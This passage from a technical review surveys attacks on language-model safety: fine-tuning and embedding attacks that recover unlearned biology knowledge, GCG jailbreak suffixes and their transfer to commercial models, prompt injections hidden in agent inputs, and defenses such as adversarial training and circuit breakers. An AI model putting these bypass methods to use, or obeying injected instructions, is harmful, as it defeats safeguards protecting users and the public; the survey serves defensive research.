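| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
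| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

The best text attacks recovered between 1 and 14 points, and every unlearned model still scored below 46%, the score from always choosing the longest answer. Attacks on vectors or weights recovered more than 30 points in every case except TAR, whose model could barely hold a conversation.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. One training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. An update that small on harmless material can't have taught the models the answers. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, although their appendix lists some that took 25 and 50. Their embedding attack took 600 passes forward and back through the model.

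The results of one attack can also help an auditor predict those of another. Across the 65 models, the best text attack tended to recover more knowledge where the embedding attack also recovered more. Attacks on internal vectors, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text showed the same relationship with the best text attack. Fine-tuning on biology texts was less useful for predicting how vulnerable a model was to text attacks, but it gave a cautious upper estimate. The better of the full and LoRA versions recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

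Che and colleagues then used an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker this time, and they still describe only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as predictive. All 65 models descend from one original, and most are successive versions from eight training runs, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

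Given these results, an auditor can't conclude from a failed embedding attack that the knowledge is gone. One small change to the model's weights can recover knowledge that none of the auditor's inputs could. This may be because unlearning scrambled the internal vectors that an input would have to act through but left most of the weights that encode the facts intact.

### Models that never saw the material

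O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on the biology behind WMDP-Bio. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a second model to select which flagged documents to restore in the last stage of training. Scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

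They also made two versions of the test in which it was harder to guess the answer from the choices. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. The second had the model rate each possible answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, far more than the few steps that undid unlearning in Che and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change their biology scores, but it quickly restored the knowledge of models protected only by circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal vectors on a chosen topic. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not many, and that attackers may find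 good training data harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained universal perturbations of the prompt's internal vectors at several depths, starting from the lowest layer. These attacks raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. They suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

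The experiments on unlearned models lacked this never-trained comparison. A universal attack can raise a multiple-choice score even when there is little or no knowledge to recover, so Che and colleagues' precaution does not fully rule out false recoveries. False recoveries are a smaller problem for their fine-tuning results, where many models came close to the original model's score after training on harmless texts.

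A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract at once. An attacker would first need the documents, but could then probably replace the abstract with a learned prefix, since Eyuboglu and colleagues trained prefixes that let a model answer questions about a long document.

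Filtering seems to work better for some targets than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not resist fine-tuning attacks more consistently than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

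Hacking skill may be closer to a general tendency in this respect. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more tasks than the earlier Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

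K3.1 Pro is not a clean example of a model that never learned something, because it kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training and did no new pretraining, as the Korean forum post *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) explains. Exploiting a flaw also depends on reading, writing and debugging code, which Moonshot was training the model to do better. An embedding attack would add little, since the released model already solves four in five tasks without one.

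## What text suffixes can do compared with free vectors

Most people can only send text to the models they use, through a chat window or an API, and the provider's software splits that text into tokens and looks up their embeddings. An attacker can't use a learned vector against such a service without finding ordinary tokens that have the same effect.

### Why the nearest words don't work

The simplest conversion is to replace each learned vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to a text chosen in advance. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks or random sentences. The constrained prompts' nearest tokens reproduced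 the chosen text almost word for word, yet the prompts averaged 91.9% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 92.4% for unconstrained ones.

Rounding these vectors to tokens would give an irrelevant sentence, because the useful part of each vector is its small offset from a token, which rounding removes. Rounding most of Zheng and colleagues' trained safety prompts would return the written prompt, while Chen and colleagues' defensive vectors are far too large to be close to any token.

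*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes PEZ, a 2023 method that tries to close this "projection gap". At every training step, PEZ rounds the vectors to tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded vectors, and applies it to the unrounded ones. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes other methods that have a language model translate the soft prompt into a written instruction.

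### Searching over tokens

Gradient descent can improve a free vector in many small steps, but it can't adjust a text suffix this way because tokens are discrete. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose among tokens. The attack appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and, like the later embedding attacks, tries to make the model begin its response by agreeing. GCG uses the gradient to find token replacements that might help, tests a sample of them on the model, and keeps the best one.

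The table compares it with two earlier methods. The first two result columns show how often the model wrote a given harmful text exactly. The last two show how often one suffix, found using 25 requests, worked on 100 other requests. All figures are percentages.

| Search method | Exact text, Vicuna 7B | Exact text, Llama 2 7B | Held-out requests, Vicuna 7B | Held-out requests, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
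| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |

All three methods search the same set of suffixes. AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position to change before it tests any replacements, yet on Llama 2 it did less than half as well. A low success rate may therefore reflect the search method more than the model. Searching for a separate suffix for each request worked on only 56% of requests to Llama 2, while a single suffix worked on 84% of similar requests. Suitable suffixes must therefore have existed for many of the requests where the individual search failed.

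On Llama 2, text suffixes did nearly as well as free vectors. Schwinn and colleagues' single learned vector stopped the model from refusing about 90% of held-out requests from the same collection. However, they measured success by checking for refusal phrases, while Zou and colleagues allowed for human judgment.

Text also has an advantage over vectors, because an attacker can paste the same suffix into a different model. A vector learned for one model means nothing to another that has different embeddings. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests:

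| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With one suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The PaLM 2 figures are generous because a request counted as a success if any of eight responses was harmful. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models worked well because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the result depended partly on the similarity between the models. Transfer peaked partway through the optimization, then declined as the suffix specialized to the models used to find it.

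### How much more a vector controls

Schwinn and colleagues estimate that attacks on embeddings are four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. Their individual attacks took an average of nine steps to make the model begin its response by agreeing. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, GCG tested about a quarter of a million candidate suffixes per request, or roughly 28,000 for each of those nine steps. A step on vectors takes perhaps three times as much compute as testing one suffix, because it also computes a gradient, so a factor of about 10,000 is plausible. But this calculation compares the average time to a first success with the time for a full token search, so it exaggerates the gap when the token search succeeds early.

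The two also differ in how much output they can dictate. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the vectors at the first few positions of a random text, just after the embedding layer, to make a model continue with a random sequence of tokens. If an attacker controls the vectors at a positions and the same change has to produce a different chosen output for each of n texts, the longest output that works about half the time is

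t = κa/n

where κ depends on the model. It was 24 tokens for Pythia 70M, an open model with 70 million weights, and 128 for Pythia 1.4B. The second figure is close to the 139 tokens of random words that Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector for that model.

Fort then replaced tokens instead of changing vectors. On Pythia 70M, it took about eight input tokens to control one output token. A vector controlled about 200 times as much output as a token. Most of this difference comes from capacity, since a vector in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, about 525 times as many bits as a token carries. Per bit, tokens were 2.6 times as effective, perhaps because the model was trained on them.

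A better search might need fewer than eight tokens. But no search could reliably find a suffix that produces a random output with more tokens than the suffix, because there are more possible outputs than suffixes. The gap between free vectors and text tokens is therefore at least 24 to 1 for Pythia 70M and 128 to 1 for Pythia 1.4B. It should widen in larger models, where vectors have more dimensions but a token still carries about 16 bits.

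Random output is the hardest kind to produce with text inputs. Zou and colleagues' harmful texts averaged 16 tokens, and 20-token inputs produced 57% of them exactly on Llama 2, because much of an English sentence is predictable. Removing refusal takes even less control, since the attacker only has to get the model to start answering.

### Suffixes on newer models

Text suffixes have become much less reliable. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes optimized directly on the model worked on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes the low Llama 3 rate to Meta's stronger safety training. A stricter measure of success could also explain part of the drop from Llama 2's 56%. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that judging success by the absence of refusal phrases greatly overestimates how well suffixes work.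 But *AnchorRep* reports that its measure gives similar results to that method on models where both can be compared.

Even so, the rate on Llama 3 may be only 5% because the token search misses suffixes that would work, rather than because few exist. Schwinn and colleagues' vectors got at least one harmful response to every request on the larger Llama 3 70B, with 20 tries per request.

Transfer to closed models has declined too. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search to find one suffix on Vicuna. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates stayed low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

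The most recent closed models with published transfer results are from 2025, and the test concerned prompt injection rather than refusal. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, hid instructions in the emails, files and messages that an AI agent reads, and placed optimized tokens around them. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. They selected attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3 4B and tried them on other models:

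| Model | Tokens optimized for one task, % | Tokens optimized for many tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The attacks kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but mostly failed on models outside it. This fits the suspicion that the 2023 suffixes transferred well because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

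Readable text worked better than optimized tokens and took far less computing time. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise the injected text without access to the target's weights. This text succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3 4B, compared with 24% for tokens optimized with GCG. When GPT-5 was the target, the success rate was under 5%, but texts written to work across many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations.

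In another test, choosing token replacements at random did about as well as choosing them by gradient. The gradient may be a poor guide because it describes the effect of a very small move in embedding space, while replacing a token is a large jump. Access to the weights helps an attacker who can supply vectors far more than one who is limited to text.

### What theory says about hard prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of real tokens. In this setting, the model's weights are fixed and one prompt has to work for a whole set of questions and answers.

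Their first theorem is that, given a model, a set of questions with answers, and a limit on the prompt's length, it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt makes the answers sufficiently likely, even with only one question. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof builds a transformer for which finding a prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle, so it shows that some searches are hard, but not that the search is hard for Llama 3. It also doesn't show that searching for vectors is any easier, so it can't by itself explain the gap between prompts and vectors.

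The second group of results concerns prompt length. If prompts grow more slowly than the answers, their effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero as the answers get longer. If a prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives the answer nearly the same probability for any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some specially built models. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for certain sets of questions, no fixed model can produce every possible set of answers from prompts of polynomial length.

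They contrast this with proofs that soft prompts can memorize any finite dataset, but acknowledge that those proofs use quite different settings. Meyer and colleagues' bounds limit soft prompts too, which is a reason not to read much into the contrast.

These limits may take effect only at enormous lengths. They arise because a fixed model reading tokens from a finite vocabulary can give one position only so much more attention than another. But that ratio can be very large, because attention weights grow exponentially with scores. If scores can range from −10 to 10, a position with the highest score can outweigh 485 million positions with the lowest score combined.

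The result on short prompts also concerns average loss per token, which can barely change even when a harmful answer becomes much more likely. Suppose a suffix raises the probability of the first token of a harmful answer from one in a million to one half and changes nothing else. A 500-token answer becomes 500,000 times as likely, but its average loss per token falls by only 0.026. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so a short suffix can defeat refusal without contradicting the theorem.

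The third group of results is about whether a prompt that works on some examples will work on others. Let L be the prompt's length, T the vocabulary size, and N the number of examples drawn at random. With probability 1 − δ, the success rates on those examples and on the whole distribution differ by at most ε if

N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points between a suffix's success rates on training and held-out requests, with 95% probability, takes about 176,000 training requests for a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000. The number is this large because the theorem has to cover the worst model and the worst prompt. Yu and colleagues construct a model in which 11 tokens could fit 25 random examples perfectly while failing on more than 90% of the rest. Zou and colleagues trained on only 25 requests, and their suffix for Llama 2 worked on 88%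 of those and 84% of the held-out ones. This four-point gap is evidence that Llama 2's refusals of different requests have enough in common for one suffix to affect most of them.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt:

| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
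|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| One sentence asking for a step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Summary of that problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 summaries together | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

These results only weakly support the theorems about length. The proportional prompts contained the main idea of each solution, so their success shows that hints help. They also differed from problem to problem, while the theorems concern a single prompt for all problems. The long prompt was the same for every problem, and it still helped every model a great deal. The one-sentence prompt left all four scores exactly unchanged, which is odd because random variation between runs would normally shift a few.

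### What a universal suffix does inside the model

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They optimized each suffix on a single request, tested it on hundreds of others from two collections, and judged the responses with StrongREJECT's classifier. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

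To find out how the suffixes work, researchers blocked different later parts of the text from attending to the suffix. Nearly every successful attack failed when they blocked the template tokens, the fixed markers that the software inserts between the user's text and the model's answer. With this block in place, most attacks failed even when the researchers began the model's answer with an agreeing opening, so the suffix must do more than produce that opening. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones for the same requests made most of the failed attacks succeed.

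Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the input contributed to the attention output at the last template token. In the upper half of the model, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. More universal suffixes dominated more strongly. Suppressing this dominance at least halved the attacks' success, while optimizing for it made suffixes up to five times as universal. These results are good evidence that the dominance helps cause the attacks to succeed.

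The algebra of attention would suggest this, since added positions can take nearly all of the attention away from the user's tokens. The model then has little information about the request when it would normally begin to refuse. It can still answer, presumably because the answer's tokens attend directly to the request.

The mechanism reduces the influence of the request, whatever it is, which helps explain why a suffix can work on requests it was not optimized for. But suffixes don't undo safety training in general. Even the strongest single-request suffixes on Gemma failed on at least 40% of requests. GPT-3.5 still refused several of Zou and colleagues' requests, but one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them to work. The suffixes seem to make refusal less likely rather than remove it, so the wording of the request still matters.

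Both studies also tested suffixes only on openly harmful requests, mostly from collections like the ones used to find the suffixes. Their results don't show whether a suffix weakens other behaviors learned in safety training.

### Recreating behavior with text

Lin and colleagues' written prompt recreated much of the effect of safety training on direct requests, so text can sometimes replace a weight change. A more systematic test is to start from a known internal change and look for text with the same effect. Akar (2026) did this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. In models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, Akar recorded the activations that a steering vector produced at four layers, then used a version of GCG to find a suffix that produced similar ones.

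The suffixes almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German, and they transferred well to new prompts and other models. With suffixes for a vector that suppresses refusal, the responses usually contained no refusal phrases, but a stricter judge counted the responses as harmful much less often. The German result is less surprising, because a user can get the same behavior by asking for it. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that some fine-tuned behaviors amount to a single added vector, which makes suffixes a promising way to recreate those behaviors. However, Akar did not test vectors from fine-tuned models.

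Developers who want a useful behavior rarely need to match activations. Automatic prompt optimization searches for text that improves a model's score on a task. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) notes that gradient-based methods for this more often optimize soft prompts than tokens, because tokens are not differentiable. Other methods search among whole instructions. For example, the *Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization* describes MIPRO, which uses Bayesian search to find the best combination of prompts for a task with several stages.

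Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to write prompts while fine-tuning the model that receives them. The prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the gradient can't easily pass back through them. The method therefore also trains the prompt-writing model on prompts known to produce correct answers.

A text token can carry much less new information than a free vector. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits. Encoding the earlier example of 100,000 unrelated facts at 100 bits each would therefore take at least about 590,000 text tokens, compared with about 2,050 virtual tokens.

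## Training models to resist embedding attacks

Developers can use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks as well as plain harmful requests, so that it learns to refuse even when attacked. This takes a lot of compute when the attacks are text. R2D2, a method from 2024, searches for GCG suffixes during training and needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each suffix update. Vectors are much faster to optimize, so several groups have trained on embedding-space attacks instead.

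Papers on these methods often don't distinguish between two goals. One is to resist text attacks, using embedding vectors only as an efficient substitute for text attacks during training. The other is to resist an attacker who can supply any vector. Training on vectors has worked well for the first goal, but hardened models have mostly failed at the second once someone attacked them properly.

### Perturbing the request's embeddings

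Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful request. They choose these vectors, together called δ, to make a particular harmful response ŷ more likely. None may be longer than a fixed radius ε, typically 5 to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. They then update the weights to reduce

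−log p(y | e(x) + δ; θ) + log p(ŷ | e(x) + δ; θ) − log p(y′ | x′; θ)

where y is a standard refusal, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The first term rewards refusing under attack, the second penalizes the harmful response, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term can take over and make the model refuse everything, so the method stops rewarding improvement past a set point.

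This method is called CAT. A variant, CAPO, compares the model's preferences with those of its original version and trains without ordinary conversations. Both use ten gradient steps per attack, which takes 20 passes through the model. R2D2 took 299 times as much computation as a full CAPO run and about 700 times as much as a CAT run.

The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

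| Model and method | GCG, % | PAIR, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

The gain came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO training without them, GCG's success rate against Gemma fell by only 2.5 points, or one request. Protection against readable rewordings was much less consistent, and every model got worse at conversation.

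Some of the apparent safety also came from the models reacting to how requests were phrased. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the models learned to refuse commands. Phi-3 Mini trained with CAT answered only 65% of 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story", and the R2D2 model answered 42.5%. These refusals had little effect on scores on standard exam benchmarks, which usually leave out the chat formatting that triggers them.

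### Why small changes to vectors help against text

It isn't obvious why this training should work against text attacks, because a text attack never makes such small changes. If two embeddings have the same length and point in unrelated directions, they are about 1.4 times that length apart. Replacing one token with the other would then move the embedding 14 to 28 times as far as a perturbation of 5 to 10% of that length can. The training therefore doesn't cover text attacks directly, so the model must learn something that carries over to them.

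Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in its prompt while an attacker alters the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. Training perturbs the embeddings, while the attacker alters the inputs before they are embedded, so the result covers transfer from embedding-space training to input-space attacks. But the model uses linear attention, and its inputs are continuous, so the proof doesn't cover replacing one discrete token with another.

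The bound also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty that evens out the stretching. In tests on six language models and six text attacks, CAT with this penalty gave a better balance between resistance and usefulness than CAT alone.

Some direct evidence also points to a shared weakness. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG, although their reported p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that a few underlying factors describe how well models resist its text, vector and weight attacks.

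Later methods keep the vector attack, which takes little compute, and change other parts of the training. *MixAT* (2025) adds text attacks, which should help with the rewordings that CAT often missed, and takes about as long to run as CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the examples where the attack works best. All of this work aims to defend against text attacks.

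### Perturbing the layers inside

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's inner activations instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues perturb four layers at once, each within its own radius, and only at the positions of the request. The attacker's loss is the refusal-training loss with the harmful and harmless responses swapped. The model is then trained to refuse despite the perturbation. They expected this to work better than perturbing the input because later layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there might activate the unwanted behavior more directly.

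The vectors are again cheap to find by gradient descent. Training took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, compared with 6,558 times as many for R2D2. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent, were:

| Training | PAIR | Supplied opening | GCG | Many examples plus GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| More refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
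| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

Extra refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The last row combines perturbed embeddings with perturbed activations, so it doesn't show how much perturbing the inner layers adds. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, where the combination was the most resistant on average. They also warn that their automatic judge counted too many attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. None of the six attacks in this comparison used free vectors.

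### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train a model to scramble the internal states that lead to harmful answers, whatever caused those states, without simulating an attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different inputs can lead to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it.

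Let h₀ be the original model's internal vector at some layer and h the new model's vector for the same text. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h, h₀))

which reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles or further apart. On ordinary conversations and refusals, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which keeps the model's behavior as it was. Training starts with more weight on scrambling and gradually shifts towards preservation. Because a safety-trained model would refuse most harmful requests, Zou and colleagues often remove the request and train on the harmful response alone.

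On Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the success rate of supplying the opening of a harmful answer from 84.9% to 3.3%. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also tested an embedding attack with no limit on the vectors, which succeeded on 9.6% of requests, down from 80.4%. If that figure had held up, circuit breakers would have come close to resisting arbitrary vectors.

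### Attacking the hardened models again

Circuit breakers failed against Schwinn and Geisler's improved attack, which succeeded 51.7% of the time, and 100% with 20 tries. On the Mistral model with circuit breakers, the attack raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% and then to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the attack's settings to get these results.

One fault they found in the original test explains part of the difference. The attack had often made the model begin by agreeing, but the model then repeated meaningless filler. The test scored this as resistance, although the filler came from the attack's poorly chosen starting vectors.

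Circuit breakers may still help when an attacker gets only one response, since the attack then fails on over 40% of requests to either model. But Schwinn and Geisler don't report how often the improved attack succeeds with a single response on Llama 3 without circuit breakers, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Circuit breakers can fail, and one reason may be that their training loss rewards changing the direction of internal states, which a model could do while harmful text remains fairly likely. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) identifies this risk and adds a term that directly penalizes the probability of harmful responses.

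Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their own models with perturbations of unlimited size to check that the training hadn't merely made the attack's gradients useless. The loss fell to zero for every model, and all the harmful requests got an agreeing opening well before that point. The hardened models did resist better than the originals when the perturbations stayed within the radius used in training. The check measures only the opening, so it doesn't show how many complete harmful answers would have followed. Still, the result fits the expected pattern, in which training protects only the region of embedding space it covers.

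Latent adversarial training has had less testing of this kind. In the unlearning experiments by Che, Casper and colleagues, adding it to the RMU method did not help against the strongest attacks.

### The same defenses under fine-tuning

Hossain and colleagues included five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in their benchmark. One was trained with circuit breakers, another with latent adversarial training, and the other three with ReFAT, CRL, and TAR. ReFAT erases the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. CRL extends circuit breakers by grouping the internal states of harmful requests together. TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that refusal survives it.

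| Model | Worst StrongREJECT score over nine attacks | Refusals after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 10% | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 9–13% | about 0.45 |
| Circuit breakers, latent training, ReFAT | above 0.74 | 9–13% | at least 0.40 |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | about 0.18 |

Only TAR clearly reduced the worst case, by 0.12, but the model lost more than half of its score on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives about 0.10. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but using a judge that accepted them raised the score only to 0.24. StrongREJECT rewards detailed and convincing answers, so part of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model's reduced ability to write them. Its higher refusal rate shows that part of the safety is real. Hossain and colleagues named CRL, then called Triplet, as a leading defense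 in an earlier summary, but in the current one they say that defenses largely fail.

The benchmark's embedding attack was untuned and had a mild effect on models of this size in general, so a low score on these models could mean either a strong defense or a weak attack. Schwinn and Geisler's results on circuit breakers make a weak attack the more likely explanation.

These defenses can still be useful despite their poor scores against fine-tuning. Apart from TAR, they mostly aim to protect a model whose weights stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that contain the defense. For example, Hossain and colleagues found that their own version of CRL cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 15% to 5%, although CRL did almost nothing against malicious fine-tuning.

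### Can training stop an attacker with unlimited vectors?

A defense should stop an attacker from getting answers that only the model has. It can let the attacker make the model recite a text stored in a vector, because the attacker already has that text.

No theorem rules out training a model to resist embedding attacks. The limits on soft prompts show that there are behaviors no input of a given length can produce, and a developer could in principle make harmful answers one of them. A model that was never trained on the relevant documents already can't produce the facts they contain until someone supplies those facts.

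Resistance is difficult to train when the model must keep the knowledge to answer legitimate questions. Some inputs must then lead to that knowledge, and training has to block every harmful route to it without blocking the useful ones. Adversarial training covers only a small region around each training request, so it doesn't train the model to behave well elsewhere. Enlarging the region doesn't solve the problem, because the perturbations eventually destroy the request, and the model would have to refuse inputs that it can't distinguish from harmless ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger radii generally made models more resistant and less useful.

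Rounding each input vector to the nearest token would limit a vector attack to what a text attack can do, but only if the attacker can't bypass the rounding. Anyone running the model can insert vectors after that step, and if the developer builds the rounding into the first layer's weights, the attacker can start from the second layer. Resisting every vector at the input is therefore of little use against someone who has the weights.

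I think the kinds of training tried so far cannot achieve this goal for an open-weight model that still contains the dangerous knowledge. They can make an attack slower or its results less reliable, but neither helps much when an individual attack on an ordinary model takes about a second and the attacker can keep trying.

Simko and colleagues try to make successful attacks less useful. They train on "honeypots", responses that automatic judges often label harmful but that contain no workable instructions. The model learns to avoid both honeypots and real harmful answers, but to prefer honeypots if it produces either. They report that this makes harmful failures fewer and less useful in practice, and that it can be combined with circuit breakers.

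This defense is well suited to countering embedding attacks, because they usually leave the model to choose everything after the first line. It also makes automated attacks harder to run, since the attacker needs a better judge to recognize a useful answer. The protection would be weaker against someone who knows the subject and can check the responses.

### What a limit on the vectors would buy

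Limiting the length of each vector would achieve little, because an attacker could still use any direction. Llama models also rescale every vector to a standard size before attention and feed-forward processing, so a vector a hundred times longer doesn't produce larger keys or values in the first layer. The extra length mainly makes the vector harder for later layers to change.

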